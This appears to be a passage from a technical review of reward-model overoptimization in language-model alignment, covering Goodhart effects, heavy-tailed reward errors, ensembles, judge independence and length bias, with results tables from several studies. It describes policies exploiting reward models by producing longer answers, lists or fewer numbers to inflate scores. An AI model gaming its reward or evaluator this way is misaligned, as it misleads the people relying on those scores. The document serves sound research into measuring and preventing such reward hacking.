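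PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold score and to overoptimize. KL divergence is therefore a good measure of optimization within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, though PPO reached a higher peak.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy stopped at a smaller KL divergence, but its gold score was no better than that of an unpenalized policy at the same divergence. The penalty thus had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. If this holds generally, a KL penalty prevents overoptimization only when it is strong enough to stop the policy before its gold score peaks, so a reader can't conclude that a policy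 avoided overoptimization just because it was trained with a penalty.

Collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model during training should help more. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd log k to the final gold score. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that the rounds' distances add up to d. They did not test the prediction.

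### Regressional Goodhart

Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores needs no special explanation. Suppose that a proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If a response scores c points above average, its expected quality is above average by

c × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)].

With equal variances, the fraction is one half. A response that scores four points above average is then expected to be truly better by only two points, because a high score usually reflects luck as well as quality. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, after regression to the mean.

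Random noise in the proxy score shrinks the gain in true score but can't reverse it, because the expected true gain is always a positive fraction of the proxy gain. A higher proxy score would therefore always mean higher expected quality if noise were the only error. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall during optimization, so their proxies must have had other errors too.

The table compares two hypothetical judges. The first makes only random errors, with the same variance as true quality (1.0). The second also has a flaw that makes it score one response in 1,000 at 8, although the true quality of these responses is −2.

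| n | Judge's score, noise only | True quality, noise only | Judge's score, with flaw | True quality, with flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.48 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.58 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.97 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 6.74 | −0.42 |

At n = 16, only 1.6% of prompts have an affected response among the 16, so the flaw hardly matters. At n = 1,000, 63% of prompts have at least one, and best-of-n always picks an affected response when there is one. Testing this judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs would almost never reveal the flaw.

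Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. Optimization moves the policy toward responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, where the proxy's score no longer tracks quality. For example, a proxy might learn from its training pairs that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

### Errors related to quality

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, by Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), gives an exact formula for the true gain. If training fully maximizes the average proxy reward minus λ times the KL divergence, each response's probability is its starting probability multiplied by a weight

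w = e^(proxy/λ) / E[e^(proxy/λ)],

where E is the average over the starting policy's responses to that prompt. The gain in average true quality is then Cov(quality, w), again over the starting policy's responses. Researchers can estimate it before training anything, if they have proxy and true scores for enough responses.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that the loss from using a proxy grows exponentially with its error and with 1/λ. This is true of their worst-case bound, but the actual loss can be zero. If the errors are independent of quality, their effect on the weights averages out, and the policy improves by exactly as much as one trained on the true scores with the same λ. It moves further from the starting model, however. If the errors are normally distributed with the same variance as quality, the KL divergence is twice as large, and half of the increase in the proxy score comes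 from error.

What matters for the fall is how the errors relate to quality among the responses the policy now produces. Weakening the penalty raises 1/λ, and the derivative of average quality with respect to 1/λ is

Cov(quality, proxy score),

taken over the optimized policy's own responses. This is the same calculation as for temperature. Quality stops rising when the covariance reaches zero and falls once it turns negative. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues prove the same condition for a soft version of best-of-n in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). It suggests a direct test, which is to have people rate several of the optimized policy's responses to each prompt and check whether the judge's score still rises with the ratings.

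### Heavy-tailed errors

Very rare but enormous errors cause a different problem, which Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyze in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Normal distributions are light-tailed.

Suppose the chance that a judge overrates a starting model's response by more than x points is 1/x³, for x of 1 or more. One response in a billion is then overrated by more than 1,000 points. If a policy produced such responses one time in a thousand and otherwise behaved like the starting model, its average proxy score would rise by about 1.5 points with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. If it instead produced responses overrated by more than a million points one time in a million, the gain would be the same with a divergence of only 0.00003 nats. If the judge's errors were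 normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 1.1 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score within any KL limit. Nearly all of its responses are the same as before optimization, so true quality hardly changes. The proof does not show that PPO would find such a policy. If errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that quality has no upper bound.

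To see whether reward errors are light-tailed or heavy-tailed in practice, the researchers examined two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. Scores for random strings of tokens looked light-tailed for the smaller model and were ambiguous for the larger one. A search for strings with extreme scores found none high enough to exploit. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 points, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, and the researchers measured scores rather than errors, though light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely.

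They conclude that the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiment probably fell because the reward model's errors were related to quality. Heavy-tailed errors that were independent of quality could also make the gold score fall, but only back to its starting level, because selecting for a high reward model score would never favor worse responses. The fitted curves eventually go below that level.

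A proxy's error can depend on true quality in less obvious ways than the flaw in the table. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for average ones, and its errors average zero at every level of quality. Selecting for extremely high scores still picks average responses with large positive errors, because these are more common than outstanding responses.

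### Best-of-n on problems with known answers

Much of the work since 2025 concerns overoptimization at inference time, when developers select responses without changing the policy's weights. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the shortfall in true reward compared with a good policy is at most roughly

A/n + ε√n.

Here ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary responses, and A is larger when the policy rarely produces good ones. Drawing more responses shrinks the first term by making a good one more likely to appear, but it raises the second by giving the reward model more chances to pick a bad one. The bound is lowest at n = (2A/ε)^(2/3). With A = 10 and ε = 0.1, this n is about 34, and halving ε raises it only to about 54. This is a worst-case result, but Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the shortfall grows in proportion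 to √n.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested best-of-n on reasoning problems with known answers. Llama 3.2 3B wrote the responses and a reward model from OpenAssistant picked among them.

| Problems | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

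These falls may be this large only because the reward model was weak. Yu and colleagues also trained a small network to recognize typical responses to GSM8K problems. Picking the response it rated most typical, without using the reward model, gave higher accuracy on all three sets, and at n = 512 it still scored 80.3%, 11.9% and 22.1%. The reward model was evidently poor at recognizing correct reasoning. But two newer reward models, of 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, did even worse on GSM8K, and their accuracy there also rose and then fell.

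Khalaf and colleagues argue that as n grows, average true quality either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. They state this for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose a response with proxy rank u has quality 1 + u¹⁰ − 2u¹⁰⁰⁰ + 2u¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Average quality under best-of-n is then 1.09 at n = 1, 1.73 at n = 100, 0.43 at n = 5,000 and 1.82 at n = 1,000,000, so it has at least two turning points. The claim does hold for best-of-n if quality has at most one turning point as a function of proxy rank. That condition is plausible for many reward models, but finding one peak does not prove that there are no others.

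The peak gold score rose very slowly with more preference data when Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and n up to 8,192. As they increased the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000, the peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold increase. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well.

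Their theory explains why returns diminish but not why the gold score falls. The proxy in their proof assigns each response its expected true quality given the data. Selecting for a high proxy score can only raise average true quality, so the curve flattens but never falls.

### Errors in the gold model

In nearly all of these experiments except the reasoning tests, the "true" score comes from a learned reward model, which can itself be wrong. For the riddle about holes, best-of-30,000 produced an answer about a pothole that lets in water and damages passing vehicles. That answer got a gold score of 0.55 and "A sponge" got 0.48, although most people would surely prefer "A sponge".

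Gao and colleagues point out that their setup measures only the mismatch between the proxy and the gold model, not the mismatch between the gold model and what people want. Their proxies and gold model also had the same architecture. If the models shared errors, responses that exploited those errors would have raised both scores, and the experiment would have understated the damage from optimization. Aouad and colleagues used a proxy and a gold model from different families, which makes shared errors less likely, but their proxies still learned from the gold model's labels.

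The reasoning tests avoid this problem because a wrong answer is wrong regardless of its reward model score. They confirm that best-of-n can reduce true performance, but they can't show at what level of optimization helpfulness or harmlessness peaks. That would require human ratings at many levels of optimization.

### How a judge becomes a target

A judge is no longer an independent measure of a policy once someone has used its scores to shape that policy. The clearest case is PPO on the judge's scores, but DPO on pairs that the judge labeled also counts, as in Xiong and colleagues' comparison. Other uses affect the policy less, and the table gives the largest KL divergence that each can cause.

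| Use of the judge | Example | Largest KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Training the policy | PPO on its scores | No fixed limit |
| Selecting responses | Best-of-16 | 1.8 nats per response |
| Filtering training data | Keeping the top 30% | 1.2 nats per response |
| Choosing a checkpoint or setting | Best of 20 | 3.0 nats for the whole test |

Keeping the top 30% of responses multiplies their share of the data by 1/0.3, a change of log(1/0.3) = 1.2 nats. How much of this change carries over to the policy depends on how much it learns from the filtered data. Choosing one of 20 checkpoints can make any set of test responses at most 20 times as likely, so the change is at most log 20 = 3.0 nats for the whole set. Best-of-16 on 500 prompts adds up to more than 900 nats. These figures are only a rough guide, because methods differ in how much harm they do per nat.

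Choosing a checkpoint by its proxy score is also weak optimization only if the checkpoints are not already overoptimized. During PPO, the proxy score keeps rising after the gold score has peaked, so a researcher who picks the checkpoint with the highest proxy score will tend to get the most overoptimized one.

When two models are used in succession, their errors can compound. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyzes a system in which one model filters out unsafe responses and a reward model picks the best of the rest. Suppose 1% of the policy's responses are unsafe, pass the filter and have higher reward scores than any safe response. The system then returns an unsafe response at least 63% of the time when it samples 100 responses and 99% of the time when it samples 500.

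### Comparisons after light use

After light optimization, the judge's score usually still changes in the same direction as true quality, but by too much. For the judge with only random errors, best-of-4 raises the score by 1.46 points and true quality by 0.73. This inflation matters most when comparing against a method that did not use the judge. If that method raised both the score and true quality by 1.00, best-of-4 would score 0.46 points higher even though its true quality would be 0.27 lower.

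Using the same reward model to select and judge responses also inflates win rates. If it picks the best of 4 responses and compares that one with a fresh response from the same policy, the selected response wins 80% of the time even if the scores are pure noise, because each of the five responses is equally likely to score highest. For best-of-n, this win rate is n/(n + 1), or 94% for n = 16. The win rates of around 90% in the Stanford best-of-4 project should therefore be compared with 80% rather than 50%.

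If both policies use best-of-4 with the same judge, their scores are inflated by similar amounts, which mostly cancel in the comparison. They don't cancel fully when one policy's responses vary more, because best-of-4 then selects from a wider range of judge errors.

Choosing a checkpoint usually distorts the comparison much less. As with temperatures, picking the highest-scoring of several checkpoints inflates the score slightly, but here testing on new prompts removes only the inflation due to chance in the original sample, because the judge's errors would recur. If those errors differ between checkpoints by about 0.05 points, a lead of 0.5 points over another method would still be meaningful, but a lead of 0.05 would not.

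A held-out judge can help show whether optimization has gone too far. For best-of-n, this takes only one large set of N responses per prompt. Rank them by the first judge's score, from lowest to highest. The response in position i is the best of a random n with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the held-out judge's scores with these weights gives its expected score at every n up to N, with much less noise than drawing new samples for each n. If that score peaks at n = 50 while the first judge's keeps rising, gains beyond 50 are probably not real. If it never peaks, that is weaker evidence of safety, since related reward models can share errors and the held-out judge may overrate the same responses.

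## Twenty-five equally accurate reward models that disagree

A held-out judge can reveal overoptimization only if its errors differ from those of the reward model that shaped the responses. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much the errors of nearly identical reward models differ. Models with the same accuracy on test pairs often picked different responses. A judge overrated another model's picks more when the judge and that model had started from the same pretrained network.

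### Five pretraining runs, five fine-tuning runs each

Chance affects both the pretraining of a reward model's underlying language model and its fine-tuning on preferences. To separate the two effects, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of web text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models.

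They did this at three sizes and for three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue, and checking whether a news summary is consistent with its article. For the third task, the models learned from a public dataset that labels whether a statement follows from a text, instead of from preference pairs. The table gives average accuracy on held-out data and the standard deviation across the 25 models.

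| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3% | 66.7 ± 0.7% | 86.7 ± 0.9% |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7% | 68.5 ± 0.4% | 88.3 ± 1.2% |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8% | 69.2 ± 0.6% | 91.3 ± 0.5% |

The 25 reward models were about equally accurate, but their scores diverged when one of them selected responses. Each model picked the best of n responses from an SFT policy, and the other models scored its picks. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter models on Reddit summaries.

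| n | Selector's own score | Score, same pretraining | Score, different pretraining | Same pick, same pretraining | Same pick, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 | 74% | 62% |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 | 57% | 40% |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 43% | 26% |

Two reward models with different pretraining chose different best-of-16 summaries 60% of the time. Across all three model sizes and both preference tasks, such models made the same choice in 39% to 45% of cases, compared with 55% to 70% for models that shared their pretraining, and larger models did not agree more often.

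Models with different pretraining from the selector's gave the selected summaries 76% of the gain that the selector did, at both n = 4 and n = 64. For models with the same pretraining, the share was 89% at both. Random errors would produce a constant share through the regression to the mean described in the previous section, so selection up to n = 64 seems to have exploited mostly ordinary noise. No model's average score for the selected summaries fell as n grew.

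Reinforcement learning had a stronger effect. Eisenstein and colleagues trained summarization policies against one reward model and regularly had pairs of reward models rank five of the policy's summaries for each post. The rank correlation between the models fell during training. It fell most when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower for pairs whose models had different pretraining.

### Why test accuracy misses the disagreement

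Accuracy reflects how many pairs a model got wrong but not which ones. Two models that are each right on 71.4% of pairs could agree on anywhere from 43% to 100% of all pairs. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 59%.

Best-of-2 shows how often the reward models agree on two ordinary responses from the policy. Even without strong selection, the 3-billion-parameter models chose the same one of two summaries only 78% of the time with different pretraining and 86% with the same. Models with equal accuracy can make different errors, so these may well have disagreed on the test pairs too. Eisenstein and colleagues describe them as agreeing on familiar data and diverging on new data. Reporting their agreement on the test pairs would have shown how much more they disagreed on new data.

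Selecting the best of 64 responses makes disagreement between reward models more visible because the top few responses usually have similar scores, so a small difference between two models changes which response comes first.

Test pairs also contain few of the unusual responses that optimization finds. The flaw in the previous section's example, which affected one response in 1,000, would lower a model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, less than the standard deviation across the 25 models. Many models can do equally well on the training data and the test but behave differently elsewhere, a problem statisticians call underspecification.

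### When one model picks and judges

The overrating is greatest when a reward model judges its own picks. As the previous section showed, a model that picks the best of n responses will score its pick above a single fresh response from the same policy with probability n/(n + 1), or 89% for n = 8. A perfect judge and a judge that scores responses at random would both give 89%, so the win rate is no evidence that selection improved the responses. Ties move the win rate toward 50%, and a judge that gives every response the same score produces exactly 50%.

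A held-out judge gives a lower figure, which depends on how closely its scores follow the selector's. If the two sets of scores for a prompt are jointly normal with correlation ρ, a selected response that scores z standard deviations above the selector's mean scores, on average, ρz standard deviations above the judge's mean. The table gives approximate win rates against a fresh response.

| Correlation between selector and judge | Best-of-8 | Best-of-64 |
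|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 66% |
| 0.50 | 70% | 81% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 92% |
| 0.90 | 85% | 97% |
| 1 | 89% | 98% |

These win rates are the same whether the correlation comes from real quality or from shared errors. If both models reward long answers, and length is unrelated to quality, best-of-8 could win 80% of comparisons under the held-out judge without being any better. A researcher needs other evidence about the judge to tell the two cases apart.

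### What ensembles fixed

If reward models make different errors, combining their scores in an ensemble, for example by averaging, should cancel some of those errors. Eisenstein and colleagues built some ensembles by fine-tuning one pretrained model five times, and others by fine-tuning five separately pretrained models. The table gives win rates against the SFT policy for best-of-n using the mean of the five scores. A larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data judged the comparisons.

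| Task | Parameters per model | One model | Five fine-tunings | Five pretrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, n = 64 | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries, n = 64 | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries, n = 64 | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, n = 32 | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, n = 32 | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
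| Helpfulness, n = 32 | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Ensembles with separate pretraining did best in every row. Taking the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation made little difference.

The earlier shares of 76% and 89% suggest why pretraining matters. If the models' scores are linearly related, about 76% of the variance in a score is common to all 25 of the largest summary models. Another 13% is common to fine-tunings of the same pretrained model, and the remaining 11% is specific to a single fine-tuning run. Averaging five fine-tunings of one pretrained model reduces the 11% to about 2% but doesn't reduce the 13%, so about 15% of the original variance is still noise specific to these models. Averaging across five pretrainings reduces both parts and leaves about 5%. The 76% includes true quality and any errors that all the models share, and comparing the models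 with one another can't separate the two.

One large model may be as good a use of computing power as several smaller ones. Five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models have about as many parameters in total as one 3-billion-parameter model. They did about as well on summaries (85.0% versus 85.3%) and slightly better on helpfulness (79.2% versus 77.9%).

Ensembles reduced overoptimization in reinforcement learning but did not eliminate it. The next table shows the larger judge's mean score for summaries from policies trained against the 220-million-parameter models.

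| KL penalty | One model | Five fine-tunings | Five pretrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.79 | −0.78 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

Weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the score by 1.33 points with one reward model and by 0.47 with five pretrainings. With the 3-billion-parameter ensembles, the score was still rising when the penalty reached 0.01.

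Eisenstein and colleagues also used their prompted judge, PaLM 2, to compare responses from policies trained or selected with the largest reward models. They presented each pair in both orders, sampled eight verdicts per order and took the majority. Ensembles again beat single models. But at high KL divergence, the win rates from PaLM 2's verdicts fell more clearly than the T5 judge's scores did, so the T5 scores evidently understated the overoptimization.

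### What ensembles did not fix

Eisenstein and colleagues found five ways in which policies exploited the ensemble as well as its members:

- About half of the helpfulness answers became lists, compared with 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that a Reddit summary shared with the original post also doubled.
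- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries included fewer numbers.

All five pretrained models rewarded these changes, so averaging their scores could not help. Some of the changes exaggerate a slight preference in the data, since raters preferred somewhat longer Reddit summaries. The lists have no such basis, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Some researchers use disagreement within an ensemble as a warning that a score is unreliable, but here the models disagreed little because they had extrapolated in the same direction.

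Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem that describes this limit. They treat each reward model as an independent draw from all the models a training procedure could produce, and define r̄ as the average score over all of them. As the number of models m in an ensemble grows, the true quality of a policy trained on the ensemble's mean score approaches that of a policy trained on r̄. The gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m. A large enough ensemble therefore solves the problem if r̄ equals true quality, but adding models does not remove any bias in r̄ itself.

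Suppose each model overrates lists by 1 point on average, with a random error of standard deviation 0.5. Averaging five models reduces that standard deviation to 0.22, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.05, but lists are still overrated by 1 point. r̄ also depends on which models count as possible draws. If they are all fine-tuned from one pretrained network, r̄ includes that network's peculiarities, and adding more fine-tunings will not remove them.

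A developer can't use the theorem to decide how many models to train, because its constant can be as large as e^(2B/λ)/λ, where B is the largest absolute score and λ is the KL penalty. With B = 3 and λ = 0.1, that is about 10²⁷. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles experimentally.

### How separate recent judges are

These results suggest checking what a judge shares with the method it evaluates, since using separate preference data for each is not enough to make them independent. In an earlier experiment, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on different halves of their data, one to train the policy and one to evaluate it. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both models were pretrained on the same data, so the measured gap between their scores may have understated the problem.

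Three recent studies separate the judge in other ways. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai et al., 2025) selected responses with five public reward models and judged them with a sixth. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) trained a judge on ten times as much preference data as the policy. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout et al., 2026) scored responses with the reward model that had steered them, then added an outside judge.

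| Study | Judge | What it shares with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Ichihara and colleagues | Eurus-RM-7B | Base-model family (Mistral, like the policy and one of the five selectors) |
| Berdoz and colleagues | Their own "oracle" | Preference data, including every pair the policy trained on |
| Berdoz and colleagues | Public Skywork and Starling reward models | The preference dataset |
| Berdoz and colleagues | GPT-4 | Nothing known |
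| Tejaswi and colleagues | Skywork reward models | Weights |
| Tejaswi and colleagues | LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Base-model family |

### Best-of-128 judged by Eurus-RM-7B

Ichihara and colleagues drew 128 responses to each prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table gives each selector's rank correlation with Eurus-RM-7B, followed by the share of prompts on which Eurus-RM-7B scored the selected response above a random one. OASST is the reward model that Pant used as a judge.

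| Selector | AlpacaFarm (general instructions) | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 0.39; 79.5% | 0.37; 73.3% | 0.39; 76.4% |
| SHP-Large | 0.29; 69.7% | 0.09; 47.3% | 0.38; 76.3% |
| SHP-XL | 0.35; 70.6% | 0.14; 53.7% | 0.50; 84.9% |
| PairRM | 0.33; 72.9% | 0.36; 72.0% | 0.34; 76.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.62; 97.0% | 0.60; 92.9% | 0.75; 99.2% |

With the same policy and the same n, win rates ranged from 47% to 99% depending on the selector. For best-of-128 and a rank correlation of 0.39, the normal model used above predicts a win rate of 78%, close to the measured 79.5% and 76.4%. RM-Mistral-7B exceeded its predicted win rates, reaching 97.0% on AlpacaFarm (predicted 90%) and 99.2% on helpfulness (predicted 95%). If Eurus-RM-7B had judged its own selections, the win rate would also have been about 99.2%.

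RM-Mistral-7B may be a much better reward model than the other four. But it is also the only selector from the same model family as Eurus-RM-7B, Mistral, so the two may share particular errors. Ichihara and colleagues chose Eurus-RM-7B because it is openly available and does well on RewardBench, but a model can meet both criteria without being independent of the selectors.

They wanted to compare ordinary best-of-n with variants that resist overoptimization. One variant lowers the score of any response that is unlike the other 127. On harmlessness prompts, it beat ordinary best-of-n 62.2% of the time with SHP-Large as the selector, but only 49.9% with RM-Mistral-7B. Much of the advantage with SHP-Large probably came from relying less on a selector whose scores barely agreed with those of Eurus-RM-7B. Ignoring SHP-Large and taking the most typical response also beat best-of-n, by 57.4% to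 42.6%.

The judge may also have influenced the variants slightly. The researchers tuned the strength of each correction on 1,000 separate prompts per dataset, apparently using Eurus-RM-7B's scores, while ordinary best-of-n has nothing to tune.

### A judge trained on the policy's own data

Alignment-aware decoding (AAD), the method of Berdoz and colleagues, needs both the SFT model and the DPO model trained from it. At each step, it considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability under the DPO model. It then picks the token with the highest ratio of DPO probability to SFT probability. Under DPO's formula, this ratio is a reward learned from preference pairs. AAD therefore optimizes a different learned reward from the oracle with which it is evaluated.

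For four datasets, the oracle was trained on the full training split and the policy on a random tenth of it. The extra data made the oracle more accurate than a reward model trained on the tenth alone (70.2% versus 62.4% on HH-RLHF, for example). But the oracle's training data included every pair used to train the policy, so a mislabeled pair could cause errors in both.

The oracle's 70.2% accuracy also makes the win rates hard to interpret. In one test on HH-RLHF, the oracle preferred AAD to the SFT model on 76% of prompts. If it erred at random on 29.8% of comparisons, no method could win more than 70.2%, even if its response were better every time. The oracle must have been more accurate on these comparisons than on the test pairs, or it must have favored something about AAD's responses other than quality. The first could well be true, because human labels on close pairs are noisy and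 AAD's lead may have been easier to detect.

For the other two datasets, Skywork and Nectar, the judges were public reward models that other developers had trained on the same datasets. Berdoz and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the responses. The table gives AAD's win rate over the same DPO model with greedy decoding.

| Dataset | Policy | Reward model's verdict | GPT-4's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
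| Skywork | Llama 3B | 72% | 76% |
| Skywork | Llama 8B | 78% | 77% |
| Skywork | Qwen 0.6B | 66% | 73% |
| Skywork | Qwen 4B | 74% | 75% |
| Nectar | Llama 3B | 98% | 76% |
| Nectar | Llama 8B | 99% | 76% |
| Nectar | Qwen 0.6B | 84% | 44% |
| Nectar | Qwen 4B | 85% | 54% |

The two judges give nearly the same results on Skywork, but on Nectar the reward model's figures are 22 to 40 points higher than GPT-4's. For the smallest policy, AAD is a large improvement according to the reward model but a decline according to GPT-4.

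Both reward models were linked to the method in the same way, through the dataset, so that link alone can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that Nectar's preferences are easier to learn. A reward model trained on a tenth of the data reached 93.0% accuracy on Nectar, compared with 78.1% on Skywork. If a tenth of the data is enough to reproduce nearly all of a dataset's preferences, the policy and the judge will have learned almost the same reward, including its flaws. High accuracy would then be a sign that the judge is less independent.

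For the Llama 3B policy trained on Skywork, Berdoz and colleagues also collected 502 judgments from 40 people. The raters preferred AAD to greedy decoding from the DPO model 58.7% of the time, less often than either automatic judge did. If the judgments were split evenly among the four methods compared with AAD, the margin of error on that figure is about 9 points.

### Steering and scoring with the same weights

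Tejaswi and colleagues study diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill in its tokens over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. At each step, their method, EntRGi, calculates how changing the token probabilities would affect the reward model's score and adjusts them to raise that score. The same Skywork reward model then scores the finished responses.

As an outside check, LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter judge, rates each response from 1 to 5 on five questions about relevance, correctness, clarity, completeness and safety. The table compares EntRGi with unguided sampling from Dream, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model, at temperature 0.7. The Skywork model has 1.7 billion parameters, and its scores are for the best of four responses for each method.

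| Prompts | Skywork, unguided | Skywork, EntRGi | LMUnit, unguided | LMUnit, EntRGi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 2.99 | 3.91 | 4.15 | 4.25 |
| JudgeBench | 1.65 | 2.44 | 3.91 | 3.98 |
| RM-Bench | 5.11 | 5.70 | 4.02 | 4.04 |

The gains are 0.59 to 0.92 points under Skywork but only 0.02 to 0.10 under LMUnit, where each difference has a standard error of about 0.03. LMUnit scores showed no clear improvement on RM-Bench.

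LMUnit's scores vary less in general, so its smaller numbers don't prove that the Skywork gains are false. Raising the unguided model's temperature from 0.1 to 0.7 also improved both scores, and for each point gained under Skywork, LMUnit's score rose by 0.15, 0.10 and 0.04 on the three sets of prompts. With EntRGi, it rose by 0.11, 0.09 and 0.03. The gains from guidance carried over to the outside judge almost as well as those from raising the temperature, and LMUnit's error is too large to tell whether the small difference is real.

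More guidance eventually stopped helping. Tejaswi and colleagues varied the number of adjustments per step from one to five. Between four and five adjustments, LMUnit's score on RM-Bench fell by 0.08 to 0.10 points for all three sizes of reward model, but it showed no consistent change on the other two sets of prompts. They report that the score collapses beyond four adjustments, but their detailed results show a milder decline.

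They also used the guided responses to train the policy and measured the result only with the reward model that had supplied the guidance. They report an improvement of up to 0.90 points, or 70%, over a standard reinforcement learning method. The percentage means little because the zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary.

LMUnit is not fully independent of the method either, because it is built on Qwen2.5, as is the Dream policy. The Skywork model that guided Dream is built on Qwen3. Tejaswi and colleagues also tested LLaDA, a diffusion model not built on Qwen, but report only Skywork scores for it. Scoring LLaDA's responses with LMUnit would show whether the gains hold when the judge and the policy come from different families.

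## Length, refusals and wording: what moves the score without a matching change in quality

Alignment training changes response length, refusal rate and wording, so errors in how a judge scores these features favor some methods over others. Reward models can share a bias even when they are pretrained separately, as Eisenstein and colleagues' models did in scoring lists.

### How much of a reward gain comes from length

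Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO on three kinds of preference data:

- WebGPT, where people compared long answers to general questions
- Stack, where votes on a technical forum decided which answer was better
- RLCD, where a language model wrote deliberately good and bad replies in dialogues

The reward model used to train each policy also scored its responses. To see how much of the gain in score was due to length, the researchers sorted the SFT and PPO models' responses by length into bins 20 tokens wide. They calculated the difference between the two models' mean scores in each bin, then averaged these differences, weighting each bin by its number of responses.

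| Data | SFT length (tokens) | PPO length (tokens) | Gain in mean reward | Gain at similar length | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

The 2.0% for WebGPT is the least reliable of these shares because the two models' responses hardly overlapped in length, which left few bins for a real comparison. With a stronger KL penalty, the PPO responses averaged only 120 tokens and the share rose to 15.1%. The shares for the other two datasets changed less, to 56.5% and 19.1%. Stack's share may be high because the SFT model's answers were already close to the length limit and could not grow much.

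The reward models favored length more strongly than the preference data did. The longer response won 55.7% of the pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. When Singhal and colleagues used the reward models to score eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. They also tracked the models' predictions for each training pair over several passes through the data. Confidence stayed low for most pairs, and the confident predictions mostly favored the longer response, even when that was the wrong choice.

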